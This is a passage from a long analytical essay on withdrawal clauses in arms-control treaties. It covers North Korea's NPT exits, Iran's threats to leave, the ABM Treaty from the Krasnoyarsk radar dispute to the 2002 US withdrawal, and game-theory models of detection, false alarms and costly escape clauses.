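American and North Korean officials then negotiated. On 11 June, one day before the withdrawal was due to take effect, North Korea suspended it. Bunn and Timerbaev credit this partly to former president Jimmy Carter's talks in Pyongyang, but Carter went there in June 1994, later in the crisis. His visit helped produce the Agreed Framework of that October, which restrained North Korea's production of plutonium but did not stop what appears to have been secret work on enriching uranium.

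In a joint statement with the United States in June 1993, North Korea said it would suspend its withdrawal for as long as it considered necessary. This was a convenient way out of the crisis, but it left the legal status of the notice of withdrawal undefined. The Vienna Convention lets a state revoke such a notice, but neither the Convention nor the NPT provides for suspending one.

### One day's notice in 2003

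The Agreed Framework broke down in late 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. On 10 January 2003 North Korea declared an "automatic and immediate effectuation of its withdrawal" from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, to take effect the next day. It argued that all but one day of the notice period had already run in 1993.

In its letter to the other parties, North Korea complained that President George W. Bush had included it in an "axis of evil" and that the United States was targeting it for a pre-emptive strike. These grounds are stronger than those of 1993, because a threat of attack from a nuclear power comes much closer to jeopardizing a state's supreme interests than an annual exercise does. But as Bunn and Timerbaev point out, North Korea could not rely on them while claiming that only a day of the 1993 notice period remained. That notice rested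 on the old grounds, by then ten years out of date, and new grounds required a new notice and another three months.

The length of notice is also one of the few parts of Article X that other governments can check without second-guessing the departing state, as they must when they dispute whether an event was extraordinary. Even so, the objection to North Korea's notice achieved little. Some commentators at the time treated the January letter as a new notice, which would have taken effect in April 2003. Anyone who claims that North Korea never left must argue that its reasons were too weak or that it acted in bad faith, and the treaty appoints nobody to rule on either.

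The Security Council again took no action on the withdrawal. China and Russia insisted on negotiations, and China would probably have vetoed an order to North Korea. In the six-nation talks that followed, North Korea promised in September 2005 to return to the treaty, but it did not. It tested its first nuclear device in October 2006. The Council imposed sanctions and demanded that North Korea retract its withdrawal announcement only after this test, in Resolution 1718.

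Ahlström contrasts North Korea's exit with the American one from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The United States withdrew before violating that treaty, whereas North Korea invoked the clause after violating its obligations. Ahlström feared that the lack of any penalty in either case would make other states more willing to withdraw. The UN Security Council eventually imposed heavy sanctions on North Korea, but it did so in response to nuclear and missile tests. It probably would not have imposed them for the withdrawal alone, since it had let nearly four years pass.

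North Korea's status under the NPT remains unsettled. In 2005 the Group of Eight, which included Russia, called on it to "return to full compliance" with the treaty, which implied that the treaty still bound it. According to the Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week*, written during the 2026 review conference, the other parties do not accept North Korea's exit as legally valid under Article X. The United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* puts the number of parties at 191, including North Korea.

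This refusal has some value. If North Korea is still a party, each of its weapons violates the treaty, and other members have not had to concede that one day's notice is enough. But the refusal has not brought back the inspectors. It has also let the parties avoid deciding what makes a withdrawal invalid, so the next state to leave will not know what standard the others intend to apply.

### Attempts to make leaving costlier

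After 2003, governments proposed ways to deter other members from following North Korea out of the treaty. Amending the NPT is very difficult, so most proposals would leave Article X unchanged and attach consequences to using it. Russia said in 2005 that new measures should not revise the treaty's provisions.

One proposal was to hold withdrawing states responsible for violations they committed while members. The United States, Japan and the European Union all supported this in some form at the 2005 review conference. A panel of senior figures appointed by the UN Secretary-General also supported it. The proposal largely restates Article 70 of the Vienna Convention, and it would not apply to a state that complied until the day it left. On Evans's reading of Article II, such a state could be quite close to having a weapon.

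Other proposals dealt with nuclear equipment. In 2005 the EU's members argued that anything a state had developed for peaceful purposes should stay under safeguards after withdrawal, and that equipment and material from other countries should be frozen and then dismantled or returned. Bunn and Timerbaev agree with the main principle, because a state acquires this technology by promising to use it peacefully.

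Suppliers can write such a condition into their export contracts without amending the treaty, which makes this the most practical of the proposals. It would be hard to enforce, however, because a government that has just left in order to build weapons is unlikely to hand over its reactor. It also covers only imports. North Korea received a research reactor from the Soviet Union in the 1960s, but it later learned to refine its own uranium and build its own reactors and a plutonium separation plant. A duty to return foreign equipment would have left most of that in place.

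A third idea was to involve the Security Council automatically. The United States wanted the Council to meet promptly after any notice of withdrawal. The Secretary-General's panel wanted a notice to prompt immediate verification of the state's compliance, on the Council's orders if necessary. Such an inspection in 1993 would have addressed the question North Korea was trying to avoid. But requiring the Council to meet does not oblige it to decide anything, and in both 1993 and 2003 China would have blocked a stronger response however soon the Council met.

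The 2005 conference agreed on none of this, because it could not reach consensus on any substantive issue. In Resolution 1887 (2009), the Security Council undertook to address any notice of withdrawal from the NPT "without delay" and affirmed that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before withdrawing. It also encouraged suppliers to reserve the right to demand their exports back. No state has given notice since then, so nobody knows whether the Council would keep its promise if a permanent member wanted to protect the withdrawing state.

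States have kept raising the same ideas in working papers within the NPT. The Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative, a group of twelve states that includes Australia, Germany, Japan and Nigeria, submitted *Consequences of the exercise of the right of withdrawal* (2022). The Vienna Group of Ten's *Addressing "Vienna issues"* (2024) includes a part on discouraging withdrawal, and the group submitted a paper under the same title at the next preparatory session.

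In *Recommendations for consideration by the 2026 Review Conference* (2026), the twelve states of the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative asked the conference to note that states remain responsible for past violations and that nuclear material and facilities "should remain subject to the safeguards regime" after withdrawal. They also asked it to encourage suppliers to require a right of return, in nearly the same words as Resolution 1887. These paragraphs are milder than the EU's 2005 position because they do not call for freezing or dismantling equipment and give the Security Council no role.

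The conference did not endorse even these recommendations, because it ended on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document. It was the third review conference in a row to fail, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). The main obstacle was a sentence declaring that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on criticism of Iran, which Iran refused to accept. Iran also objected that the final draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites.

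The conference failed over issues other than withdrawal, but its failure shows a difficulty in tightening Article X this way. Review conferences work by consensus, so a member that might want to leave can block a statement about what should happen to states that leave. These terms would have been easier to agree on in 1968, before any member had a reason to think they were aimed at it.

### Iran's threats

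Iran has repeatedly threatened to leave the NPT since May 2018, when the United States abandoned the 2015 agreement that had limited Iran's nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. In January 2020 an American air strike killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani. Iran then stopped observing the agreement's limits but stayed under IAEA inspection. Later that month it said it would leave the NPT if the remaining members of the agreement referred its case to the Security Council.

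Evans argued in 2021 that Iran had never violated Article II, although it had probably broken its safeguards agreement. He also thought its grounds for leaving the treaty were arguably better than those of the states that had already used supreme-interests clauses. Iran could then cite renewed sanctions and the killing of Soleimani. Neither fits the phrase "related to the subject matter" well, although the sanctions arose from the collapse of a nuclear agreement. Evans also warned that leaving might bring Iran further sanctions, isolation and war.

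Iran's case for withdrawal has become much stronger since then. Israel, which has never joined the NPT, and the United States, which is a party, bombed Iranian nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards in 2025 and 2026. These attacks were extraordinary, concerned the treaty's subject and had already happened. It is hard to think of an event, short of a nuclear attack, that would fit the wording of Article X better. However, the IAEA's Board of Governors had found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, and governments still had questions about its stock of enriched uranium.

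Iran has nevertheless stayed in the treaty. In 2025 Britain, France and Germany brought its case back to the Security Council and restored UN sanctions, essentially the step Iran had said in 2020 would make it leave. Other governments may reasonably have concluded that Iran was using the threat to bargain, and a threat becomes less useful for bargaining when a state makes it often without acting on it.

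Pressure inside Iran to withdraw from the treaty increased again in September 2026. Hossein Ali Haji Deligani, a member of parliament, submitted an urgent proposal to do so, according to the Egyptian newspaper فيتو's *مقترح برلماني إيراني للانسحاب من معاهدة عدم انتشار الأسلحة النووية* (2026). He argued that after attacks in two stages, membership brought Iran only harm. The attacks could support a notice under Article X, but the general complaint that membership brings no benefit could not, since it is not about a specific event.

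Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, a member of parliament's national security committee, replied that, on the instructions of higher officials, Iran would not leave the treaty. He thought Iran should withdraw only once it had a nuclear weapon. He warned that merely announcing a withdrawal, or debating one in parliament, could harm the country further.

A government that followed his advice could truthfully cite the bombing of its facilities even if its main reason for leaving was to keep a weapon it had built as a member. None of the legal tests for good faith deals easily with a ground that is real but is not the main reason. The notice period also creates a risk for the withdrawing state, because the three months that allow the Security Council and the other parties to respond also give its enemies time to attack. A state that fears this has some reason to finish the weapon in secret before giving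 notice, which is the outcome it is most important for the treaty to prevent.

The debate in Iran's parliament continued into the autumn. Deputy speaker Ali Nikzad said on 28 September that parliament was studying withdrawal, according to the Russian state news agency РИА Новости (*Парламент Ирана изучает вопрос о выходе из ДНЯО*, 2026). In mid-November a senior member called withdrawal a "serious national demand" (Press TV, *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran*, 2026). On 23 November the chairman of the national security committee said that members were ready to pass a withdrawal law by emergency procedure (NEWSru.co.il, *Парламент Ирана готов в экстренном порядке принять закон о выходе из договора*, 2026). Even if parliament passed such a law, the three-month notice period would begin only when Iran notified the other parties and the Security Council.

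## The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty from Soviet breach to American withdrawal, 1972–2002

The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in 2002 under the treaty's supreme-interests clause, without accusing Russia of a violation in its notice. In the 1980s, it had found the Soviet Union in breach of the treaty but had not withdrawn.

### What the treaty banned

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the treaty in May 1972 so that neither could defend its whole territory against the other's missiles. Each feared that a rival with a good national defence might strike first, expecting to shoot down the few surviving missiles fired in return. The obvious response to such a defence was to build more missiles, so a race in defences would have sped up the race in offensive weapons.

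The Congressional Research Service's *Withdrawal from the ABM Treaty* (2002) summarises the treaty's terms. Each side could have two sites with interceptor missiles, one around its capital and one around a field of long-range missiles. A 1974 protocol cut this to one site each. The Soviet Union kept its system around Moscow, while the United States defended a missile field in North Dakota but dismantled the system within months of deploying it. Article V also prohibited developing, testing or deploying defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land.

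Article XV made the treaty's duration unlimited and repeated the withdrawal wording first used in the 1963 test ban treaty. To withdraw, a party had to give six months' notice, twice what the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires, and state the extraordinary events that had jeopardized its supreme interests.

### The American warning of May 1972

The two governments had agreed much less about offensive weapons. Their Interim Agreement, signed with the ABM Treaty, froze the number of missile launchers but would expire after five years unless a fuller agreement replaced it first (text reprinted in Aerospace Corporation, 2021). The Americans worried that they would give up defences permanently and then face a growing Soviet missile force.

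On 9 May 1972 the chief American negotiator, Gerard Smith, said that if the two sides did not achieve more complete limits on offensive arms within five years, "U.S. supreme interests could be jeopardized", and this would be a basis for withdrawing from the ABM Treaty. The full statement is in the Federation of American Scientists' *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements Regarding the Treaty* (1972).

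The trigger in Smith's statement was a failed negotiation. The Soviet Union could cause that failure without breaking any rule, but the United States could also cause it by refusing reasonable terms. The statement was also unilateral, so it did not change Article XV or bind the Soviet Union to accept a failed negotiation as a ground for withdrawal. Its advantage was that Moscow knew years ahead what Washington might treat as an extraordinary event.

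The five years ended in 1977 without a new agreement, but the United States did not invoke the 1972 statement. Both governments said they would keep observing the Interim Agreement while they negotiated, and at the ABM Treaty's first five-year review that November they reaffirmed their support for the treaty. They signed the second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty (SALT II) in June 1979. The United States never ratified SALT II, but it did not invoke the statement then either.

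The United States likely had several reasons not to withdraw in 1977. The talks were still making progress, and Smith had said only that American interests "could" be jeopardized, which left the decision open. He had also said that the United States wanted to prevent this, so the warning was mainly a way to press for an agreement. Withdrawal would also have helped the Soviet Union more in the short run, since it had a working system around Moscow and the United States had closed its only site.

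### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The treaty set up a Standing Consultative Commission, where the two sides could raise complaints privately. According to an official American account reprinted by Fredsakademiet, a Danish peace website, in every early case the United States raised, either the Soviet activity stopped or further information settled the concern. The commission could not settle the dispute over a radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia.

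Article VI(b) allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward. Nitze and Timbie explained in *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk*, a 1988 memo to the American secretary of state, that large radars took longer to build than any other part of a missile defence. A country that already had such radars inland could put interceptors around them fairly quickly, so limiting the radars gave the other side years of warning.

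The Krasnoyarsk radar was about 30 storeys high. It stood more than 450 miles from the nearest border, with Mongolia, and faced north-east across Soviet territory, according to the press report *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*. The United States accused the Soviet Union of a violation in 1983. The Reagan administration first called the radar "almost certainly" a violation, then dropped the qualifier in a February 1985 report to Congress.

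Moscow replied that the radar was for tracking objects in space, for which a 1972 agreed statement permitted large radars. But in a note of December 1986, published by the National Security Archive, the Soviet official Vitaly Katayev acknowledged that the radar contradicted Article VI(b) because its antenna faced inward. Moscow also complained about a new American radar at Thule in Greenland, which was outside American territory. The United States answered that it was modernising a station that predated the treaty.

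In August 1988, after the treaty's third five-year review, the U.S. government's *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* (1988) called the limits on radars "essential provisions" of the treaty, wording close to the Vienna Convention's definition of a material breach. But the United States said only that it would "have to consider" declaring one. It reserved all its rights under international law, which protected it from the argument that it had accepted the violation by continuing with the treaty for five years. It also said that no new agreement on strategic weapons was possible until the Soviet Union dismantled the radar.

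Staying in the treaty probably suited the United States better than leaving. The radar was unfinished, and withdrawal would have let the Soviet Union complete it legally and build more. The United States had no defence ready to deploy, because President Ronald Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, announced in 1983, was still a research programme. His administration had also found a way to loosen the treaty's limits without withdrawing. In October 1985 it announced a new reading that would let it test space-based defences using new technologies, although it said it would follow the stricter reading for the time being.

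The Soviet Union made concessions in stages. In July 1988 it offered to dismantle the radar if the United States promised to observe the ABM Treaty for nine or ten more years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*. In September it proposed turning the site into a space research centre. The two sides also disagreed about how much to destroy. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that Soviet negotiators wanted to remove only the transmitter antenna and keep its building. Nitze and Timbie wanted both antennas and their buildings destroyed, so that restarting would take as long as starting from scratch.

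Construction of the radar stopped in October 1988. A year later the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted a treaty on strategic weapons, dropped his conditions. In September 1989 his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Americans that the radar was for early warning and that the Soviet Union had put it there for convenience and to save money (Arms Control Wonk, 2019). In October he publicly admitted "an open violation" of the ABM Treaty (Los Angeles Times, *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*). Demolition began in the spring of 1990, and the two countries signed the strategic arms treaty, START I, in July 1991.

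The United States thus got full compliance without suspending or leaving the treaty. This took about seven years, which was tolerable only because the radar was not yet working. Success also depended on Gorbachev wanting a new treaty, which Washington could withhold. If the violation had been an operating weapon, or if Gorbachev had not wanted that treaty, the same patience could have left the United States exposed.

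### The decision to leave

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, it was unclear who the other party to the ABM Treaty was, or whether the treaty had survived. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine signed a memorandum in 1997 to make the four former Soviet states joint successors, but it never took effect. Meanwhile, American interest in missile defence had shifted from countering the Soviet arsenal to countering smaller ones. In 1999 Congress committed the country to deploying a national defence against a limited missile attack as soon as the technology allowed.

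President Bill Clinton tried to amend the treaty to permit one site with 100 interceptors in Alaska, but Russia refused. President George W. Bush, who took office in January 2001, wanted defences that could attack missiles at every stage of flight, possibly from ships and from space. *Ballistic missile defence and nuclear arms control*, Kile's chapter in the 2002 yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, traces how talks with Russia then failed. By September Russia was willing to consider changes that kept the ban on a national missile defence. The United States wanted to test freely, but Russia wanted to discuss the tests one by one, which the Bush administration feared would give Moscow a veto. In October the Pentagon postponed three tracking tests that would have violated the treaty. The last attempt at a compromise failed around the presidents' summit in November.

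On 13 December 2001 the United States gave notice of withdrawal to all four former Soviet states. The text, in the U.S. State Department's *U.S. Diplomatic Notes on ABM Treaty* (2001), called relations with Russia "cooperative rather than adversarial", and the extraordinary events it listed concerned other states and groups. It said that since 1972 a number of states and "non-state entities" had acquired or were seeking weapons of mass destruction, that some had recently shown they were prepared to use them against the United States, and that several states were developing long-range missiles. The United States had therefore concluded that it must develop, test and deploy missile defences. The withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002.

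### Whether the stated events met the clause

The case that they did starts from the self-judging words "if it decides". The American Society of International Law's *Proposed Missile Defenses and the ABM Treaty* (2001) noted that the treaty had no mechanism for evaluating a party's decision. New states' missiles were clearly related to the treaty's subject. The threat came from countries outside the treaty, but American negotiators had insisted on an exit from the test ban for a similar threat, a nuclear test by China. North Korea's launch of a three-stage rocket over Japan in 1998 was evidence of the missile threat. The United States also followed the procedure by giving its reasons and waiting six months, and it had put off the tests that would have broken the treaty.

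The case against is mostly about timing. Bush called for extensive missile defences during his campaign in 2000. Kile records that in August 2001 Bush said he would withdraw "at a time convenient to America". Governments do not usually describe emergencies this way. The attacks of 11 September came afterwards, and the hijackers used airliners rather than missiles. The other events in the notice had built up over nearly thirty years. In his *Remarks Announcing the United States Withdrawal From the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, Bush (2001) objected that the treaty "hinders our Government's ability" to develop defences, but the treaty's purpose was to prevent national defences. The United States had also pressed Russia to withdraw jointly, although nothing extraordinary had jeopardized Russia's interests.

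A usable defence faced technical as well as legal obstacles. A Pentagon report of August 2000 had found the technology too immature to predict realistic deployment dates. The administration could answer that the treaty's limits on testing were part of the reason, which is a fair point about sea-based and space-based systems. The argument is weaker for land-based interceptors, which the treaty allowed the United States to test at agreed ranges and which had hit their targets twice in 2001.

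On balance, the American withdrawal looks like a policy choice expressed in the clause's terms. It was not really pretextual, because the United States openly said that it wanted missile defences and then built them. It easily passes the honest-belief test for self-judging clauses. The claim that the events were extraordinary is weak. If a gradual change over three decades is enough, a government can invoke the clause at almost any time with little more than notice and an explanation.

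### The president's power to suspend or withdraw

On 15 November 2001, four weeks before the notice of withdrawal, the Justice Department gave the White House a legal opinion on whether the president could suspend only the articles that prevented the development and testing of missile defences. *Authority of the President to Suspend Certain Provisions of the ABM Treaty* (Yoo and Delahunty, 2001) concluded that he could, without Russia's agreement or the Senate's approval.

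They argued that the Constitution gives the president all executive power over foreign affairs except what it expressly assigns elsewhere. It requires two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty but does not mention ending one, so they held that this power belongs to the president. They reasoned that the power to end a treaty includes the lesser power to suspend all or part of it. They also argued that partial suspension is not an amendment, which would need the Senate's consent, because the text stays the same and the suspended articles can take effect again.

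The examples of partial suspension give less support for acting against a partner that was complying. President Ulysses Grant suspended an extradition clause in 1876 after Britain released two fugitives the United States wanted. Reagan suspended American security obligations to New Zealand in 1986 after it refused a port visit by an American warship. In both cases the United States was responding to what it regarded as a breach, whereas it was not invoking any Russian breach of the ABM Treaty.

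Yoo and Delahunty wrote that the president's constitutional power to suspend "does not hinge on" whether international law permits it, and conceded that other states might impose sanctions. The ABM Treaty, like New START later, had no suspension clause, so suspending a few articles without Russia's consent or a Russian breach would very probably have violated international law. Complete withdrawal was lawful, even though it did more damage to the treaty. The Justice Department disowned their memo's broad claim about suspension in January 2009.

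Opponents in Congress had their best chance before the United States gave notice of withdrawal. Senate Democrats added a provision to the 2002 defence bill that would have barred tests violating the treaty unless Congress approved them, but dropped it after 11 September to show unity on national security. In early June 2002 Senator Russ Feingold tried and failed to open a Senate debate on the withdrawal, according to The Nation's *Denied Permission to Sue, Feingold Still Pushes ABM Treaty Fight*. On 6 June Representative Dennis Kucinich offered a House resolution that the president should seek Congress's approval. The Speaker ruled that the House could not take it up then, and members voted 254 to 169 to set aside an appeal.

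Kucinich and 31 other members of Congress sued on 11 June, two days before the withdrawal took effect. Judge John Bates dismissed the case, *Kucinich v. Bush*, that December without deciding whether the president needed Congress's approval to withdraw. He held that the members had no standing to sue, because any injury was to Congress as a whole, which had not authorised the suit. He also held that ending a treaty was a political question for Congress and the president to settle. He pointed out that Congress could act in other ways, such as refusing to fund missile defences.

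Bates relied partly on *Goldwater v. Carter*, in which members of Congress had challenged President Jimmy Carter's decision to end a defence treaty with Taiwan. The Supreme Court ordered that case dismissed in 1979, but no majority of the justices agreed on a reason. The Arms Control Association (2003) reported that Kucinich's group did not appeal. The constitutional question therefore remained open, but in practice a president could withdraw from a treaty without Congress's approval unless Congress acted as a body. A foreign government that signs an arms treaty with the United States depends on sixty-seven senators to approve it and on every later president not to withdraw.

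### Russia's response

Russia did not contest the withdrawal's legality. *Letter dated 13 December 2001 from the Permanent Representative*, from Russia's ambassador to the United Nations, Sergey Lavrov (2001), contains a statement by President Vladimir Putin. Putin accepted that the treaty gave each party a right to leave in exceptional circumstances. He called the decision mistaken but said it did not threaten Russia, which had long been able to overcome missile defences. He asked for a legally binding agreement to cut each side's strategic warheads to between 1,500 and 2,200.

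Kile attributes this restraint mainly to Putin's desire for better relations with the United States to help Russia's economy, and to his need for mutual cuts because Russia could not afford to maintain its arsenal. The two countries signed a treaty on 24 May 2002, three weeks before the American withdrawal took effect. It limited each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed warheads by the end of 2012, and either party could leave on three months' notice without citing any extraordinary event.

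Russia carried out one threat, which was to leave START II, a 1993 agreement that would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads. When the Russian parliament approved the agreement in April 2000, the ratification law listed an American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty among the extraordinary events that would entitle Russia to leave (*U.S. Withdrawal from the ABM Treaty*, Russian Life, 2000). This warning was clearer than the American one of 1972 because nobody could dispute whether the event had happened. On 14 June 2002, the day after the American withdrawal took effect, Russia declared that START II no longer bound it.

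The warning did not deter the United States, probably because Russia had little to withhold. Boese (2002), in *Russia Declares Itself No Longer Bound by START II*, called Russia's announcement more symbolic than substantive, because START II had never taken effect and the two presidents had just signed its replacement. But the new treaty did not ban missiles with several warheads, so Russia could keep the type that START II would have eliminated.

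Whether the withdrawal set off a new arms race is still disputed. PBS (2001) reported that Senator Carl Levin predicted an "action-reaction cycle" at the time. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021) maintains that American missile defences have never started an arms race and that American restraint never stopped a rival's build-up. Russia's mild reaction in 2002 fits that view. In March 2018, however, Putin presented new nuclear weapons designed to get past missile defences and described them as Russia's answer to the American withdrawal. He may have wanted them anyway, but the withdrawal gave him a public justification.

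## What research says about exit clauses, false alarms and the price of leaving

The United States did well in the Krasnoyarsk dispute partly because it spotted the radar years before the radar could work. North Korea lost little at first by leaving the NPT, which was one reason it left. Economists and political scientists have modelled how soon a state detects cheating and how much a state loses by leaving. Other scholars have counted how often states leave treaties and on what terms.

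### When restraint pays

The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by cheating whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither cheated. Suppose two states have agreed not to build a weapon. In each period, each state either complies or builds in secret, with these payoffs:

| Outcome for one state | Symbol | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
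| It builds while the rival complies | T | 5 |
| Both comply | R | 3 |
| Both build | P | 1 |
| It complies while the rival builds | S | 0 |

If the states play only once, both build and each gets 1. If they expect to keep playing, each can threaten to respond to cheating by building in every later period. Whether that threat deters cheating depends on how much a government cares about the future. The *discount factor*, written δ, is the value today of one unit of payoff in the next period. It lies between 0 and 1, and is high for a patient government that expects the rivalry to last.

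Suppose the rival discovers cheating only after k periods. A state that always complies gets R in every period, which is worth R/(1 − δ) in total. A cheat gets T for k periods and P in every period after that, which is worth [T(1 − δᵏ) + Pδᵏ]/(1 − δ). Complying is at least as good if R ≥ T(1 − δᵏ) + Pδᵏ, which rearranges to:

δᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With the payoffs above, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.50. If the rival detects cheating after one period, a discount factor of 0.50 is enough for restraint. If detection takes three periods, the discount factor must be at least the cube root of 0.50, about 0.79. So when detection is slow, only more patient governments will comply. If the rival can detect and answer a violation before the violator gains anything, k is zero and cheating is never worthwhile. The unfinished radar at Krasnoyarsk came close to that case.

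The condition also depends on how much a secret lead is worth. If it were worth 20 instead of 5, the discount factor would have to be about 0.89 with detection after one period and 0.96 with detection after three. A treaty on a weapon that might decide a war therefore needs much faster detection than one on a weapon that gives a small advantage.

The same formula gives a rough estimate of a notice period's effect. If a state announces its withdrawal and keeps complying until the notice runs out, its rivals can start preparing on the day of the announcement. Its head start is therefore the time they need to respond minus the notice period. If they need three periods and the notice lasts two, the head start is one period and the required discount factor falls from 0.79 to 0.50. This assumes that the state does not prepare in secret before the announcement, which is doubtful under a treaty like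 the NPT that permits much of the preparation.

This basic model gives no state a good reason to leave because its payoffs never change, but in practice payoffs do change. If a non-party's build-up cut the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 0.5, while building was still worth 1, even a state with no wish to cheat would want to stop complying. An exit clause exists for that situation, but the other parties may not be able to tell whether the payoffs have changed.

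### Why a single alarm should not end a treaty

The model also assumes that a state that detects cheating is certain of it. Real monitoring produces false alarms, and when cheating is rare, most alarms can be false even if the monitoring is fairly good. Suppose that 5% of rivals cheat, and that monitoring flags 80% of cheaters and 10% of honest rivals. Out of 1,000 rivals, it would flag 40 of the 50 cheaters and 95 of the 950 honest ones. Only 40 of the 135 alarms, about 30%, would be true.

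A clause that ended the treaty automatically at the first alarm would therefore do so by mistake about seven times in ten. Even if both states complied, a 10% chance of a false alarm in each period would leave their treaty with only about a 35% chance of lasting ten periods.

Waiting for a second alarm helps because, if the two alarms are independent, about 77% of the rivals that set off both are cheating. But requiring both catches only 64% of cheats, compared with 80% for one alarm, and waiting takes time, which raises k. The alarms also may not be independent, since analysts who misread one satellite photograph may misread the next in the same way.

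The economists Edward Green and Robert Porter studied a similar problem among firms in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984). Cartel members agree to limit output, but each sees only the market price. A low price may mean that a member is cheating or that demand is weak. In their model, the firms respond to a price below a set level by competing fully for a fixed time, then go back to limiting output. No firm cheats, so weak demand causes every price war. The firms still respond to low prices this way because cheating would become profitable if they ignored them.

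So treaty parties can't safely ignore alarms just because most are false. They need a response that is certain enough to deter cheating but mild enough that the treaty survives a false alarm. The payoffs above illustrate this with a discount factor of 0.9 and, in each period, a 10% chance of an alarm if both states comply and an 80% chance if one cheats. If the first alarm ends the treaty for good, the parties keep only about 53% of the gain that perfect monitoring would give them over permanent rivalry. If each alarm suspends the treaty for two periods, they keep about 85%.

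The two-period suspension is also just long enough to deter cheating. Each state loses about 3.2 in present value from it. Cheating makes a suspension 70 percentage points more likely in the next period, so the expected loss is 0.9 × 0.7 × 3.2, or slightly over 2, while the gain from cheating is exactly 2. A one-period suspension would be too short. The margin is small, so with somewhat worse monitoring the parties would need a longer suspension.

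In *Tacit Bargaining, Arms Races, and Arms Control* (1990), the political scientists George Downs and David Rocke applied this kind of reasoning to arms races, in which each side sees only imperfectly what the other is building. In later work they argued that when governments are unsure what domestic pressure they will face, they agree on shorter punishments and therefore settle for less cooperation.

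Limited punishment suits arms control less well than a cartel. A firm can cut its output again next month, but a state that builds weapons during a suspension still has them afterwards. Suspending only data exchanges or inspections is closer to the limited punishment in Green and Porter's model.

### Making escape costly

Limited punishment deals with suspected cheating. An agreement can also let a state openly stop following a rule for a while, as long as it accepts a penalty. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, modelled such *escape clauses* in trade agreements, which let a government protect an industry from imports without leaving or violating the agreement.

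The model has two identical countries. In each period, a shock changes how hard firms press their government for protection. Each government knows the pressure it faces now, but not the pressure on the other government or any future pressure. It can keep trade open, use the escape clause and pay a fixed cost, or cheat. It keeps trade open unless protection would gain it more than the fixed cost, in which case it pays, protects the industry for one period and then returns to the agreement. The other country does not retaliate, because it may want to use the clause itself later.

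The cost of using the clause has an upper limit, above which a government would do better to cheat and lose the agreement for good. Above that limit, nobody uses the clause, and the first severe shock ends the agreement. If the cost is very low, governments use the clause constantly and the agreement achieves little. Rosendorff and Milner conclude that a moderate cost makes both countries at least as well off as having no escape clause. It can also sustain cooperation between governments that are too impatient to be deterred by the threat of permanent punishment. A government that wants to keep the agreement pays voluntarily, so no outside enforcer has to collect the payment. An international body only has to report whether the government paid.

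They also argue that escape clauses make agreements easier to reach. The political scientist James Fearon had pointed out that the more states care about the future, the harder they bargain before signing, since they may have to live with the terms for a long time. Patience helps sustain a treaty but can delay agreement on it. If states know they can get temporary relief later, the initial terms matter less.

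The trade record gives the theory some support. Under the GATT trade treaty, a government that used the main escape clause, Article XIX, had to compensate exporters or face retaliation. Governments invoked it 150 times between 1950 and 1994, but they used the cheaper antidumping rules, which allow duties on unfairly low-priced imports, more than 2,000 times after 1970. Article XIX also required the strictest proof that imports had caused injury, which could also explain the difference.

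Later research has questioned how much the compensation mattered. Helfer's *Flexibility in International Agreements* reviews work by the political scientist Krzysztof Pelc, who found that compensation and retaliation under Article XIX declined until they were trivial. Governments came to rely instead on *appeals to exception*, in which a state must show that specified conditions exist and others can challenge its claim. For example, when the United States imposed emergency tariffs on steel in 2002, other members challenged them through the World Trade Organization's dispute system. Pelc treats requiring compensation and requiring proof as alternative ways to prevent abuse.

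### When no price separates emergencies from pretexts

In Rosendorff and Milner's model, the cost sorts governments by how much pressure they face. A treaty drafter worried about pretexts also wants it to sort them by honesty. Suppose leaving is worth 8 to a state in a real emergency and 3 to a state with only a pretext. Any cost between 3 and 8 separates the two. At a cost of 5, the state in an emergency gains 3 by leaving, while the state with a pretext would lose 2, so it stays. Other members can then infer that a state that leaves despite the cost faces a real emergency.

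A penalty for leaving separates real emergencies from pretexts only if leaving is worth more to the state facing the emergency. If leaving is worth 8 to both states, a penalty below 8 lets both leave and a penalty above 8 stops both. If it is worth 8 in the emergency and 10 under the pretext, a penalty of 9 keeps in the state that needs to leave and lets out the one that should stay. A state that wants to win an arms race may well value its freedom as much as a state that fears losing one. In that case, a state's willingness to accept the penalty is not evidence of its motive, although the penalty still reduces the number of exits.

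A burden on leaving can still separate the two if it is heavier for a dishonest state than for an honest one. A duty to prove the emergency might have this effect, since a state can more easily document a real threat than an invented one. This is close to the appeals to exception that Pelc describes. But someone must examine the evidence, and the duty does not help when the threat is real but is not why the state is leaving. Bagwell and Staiger (2004), in *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure and the GATT/WTO Escape Clause*, study a related problem, in which only the government itself knows how much political pressure it is under.

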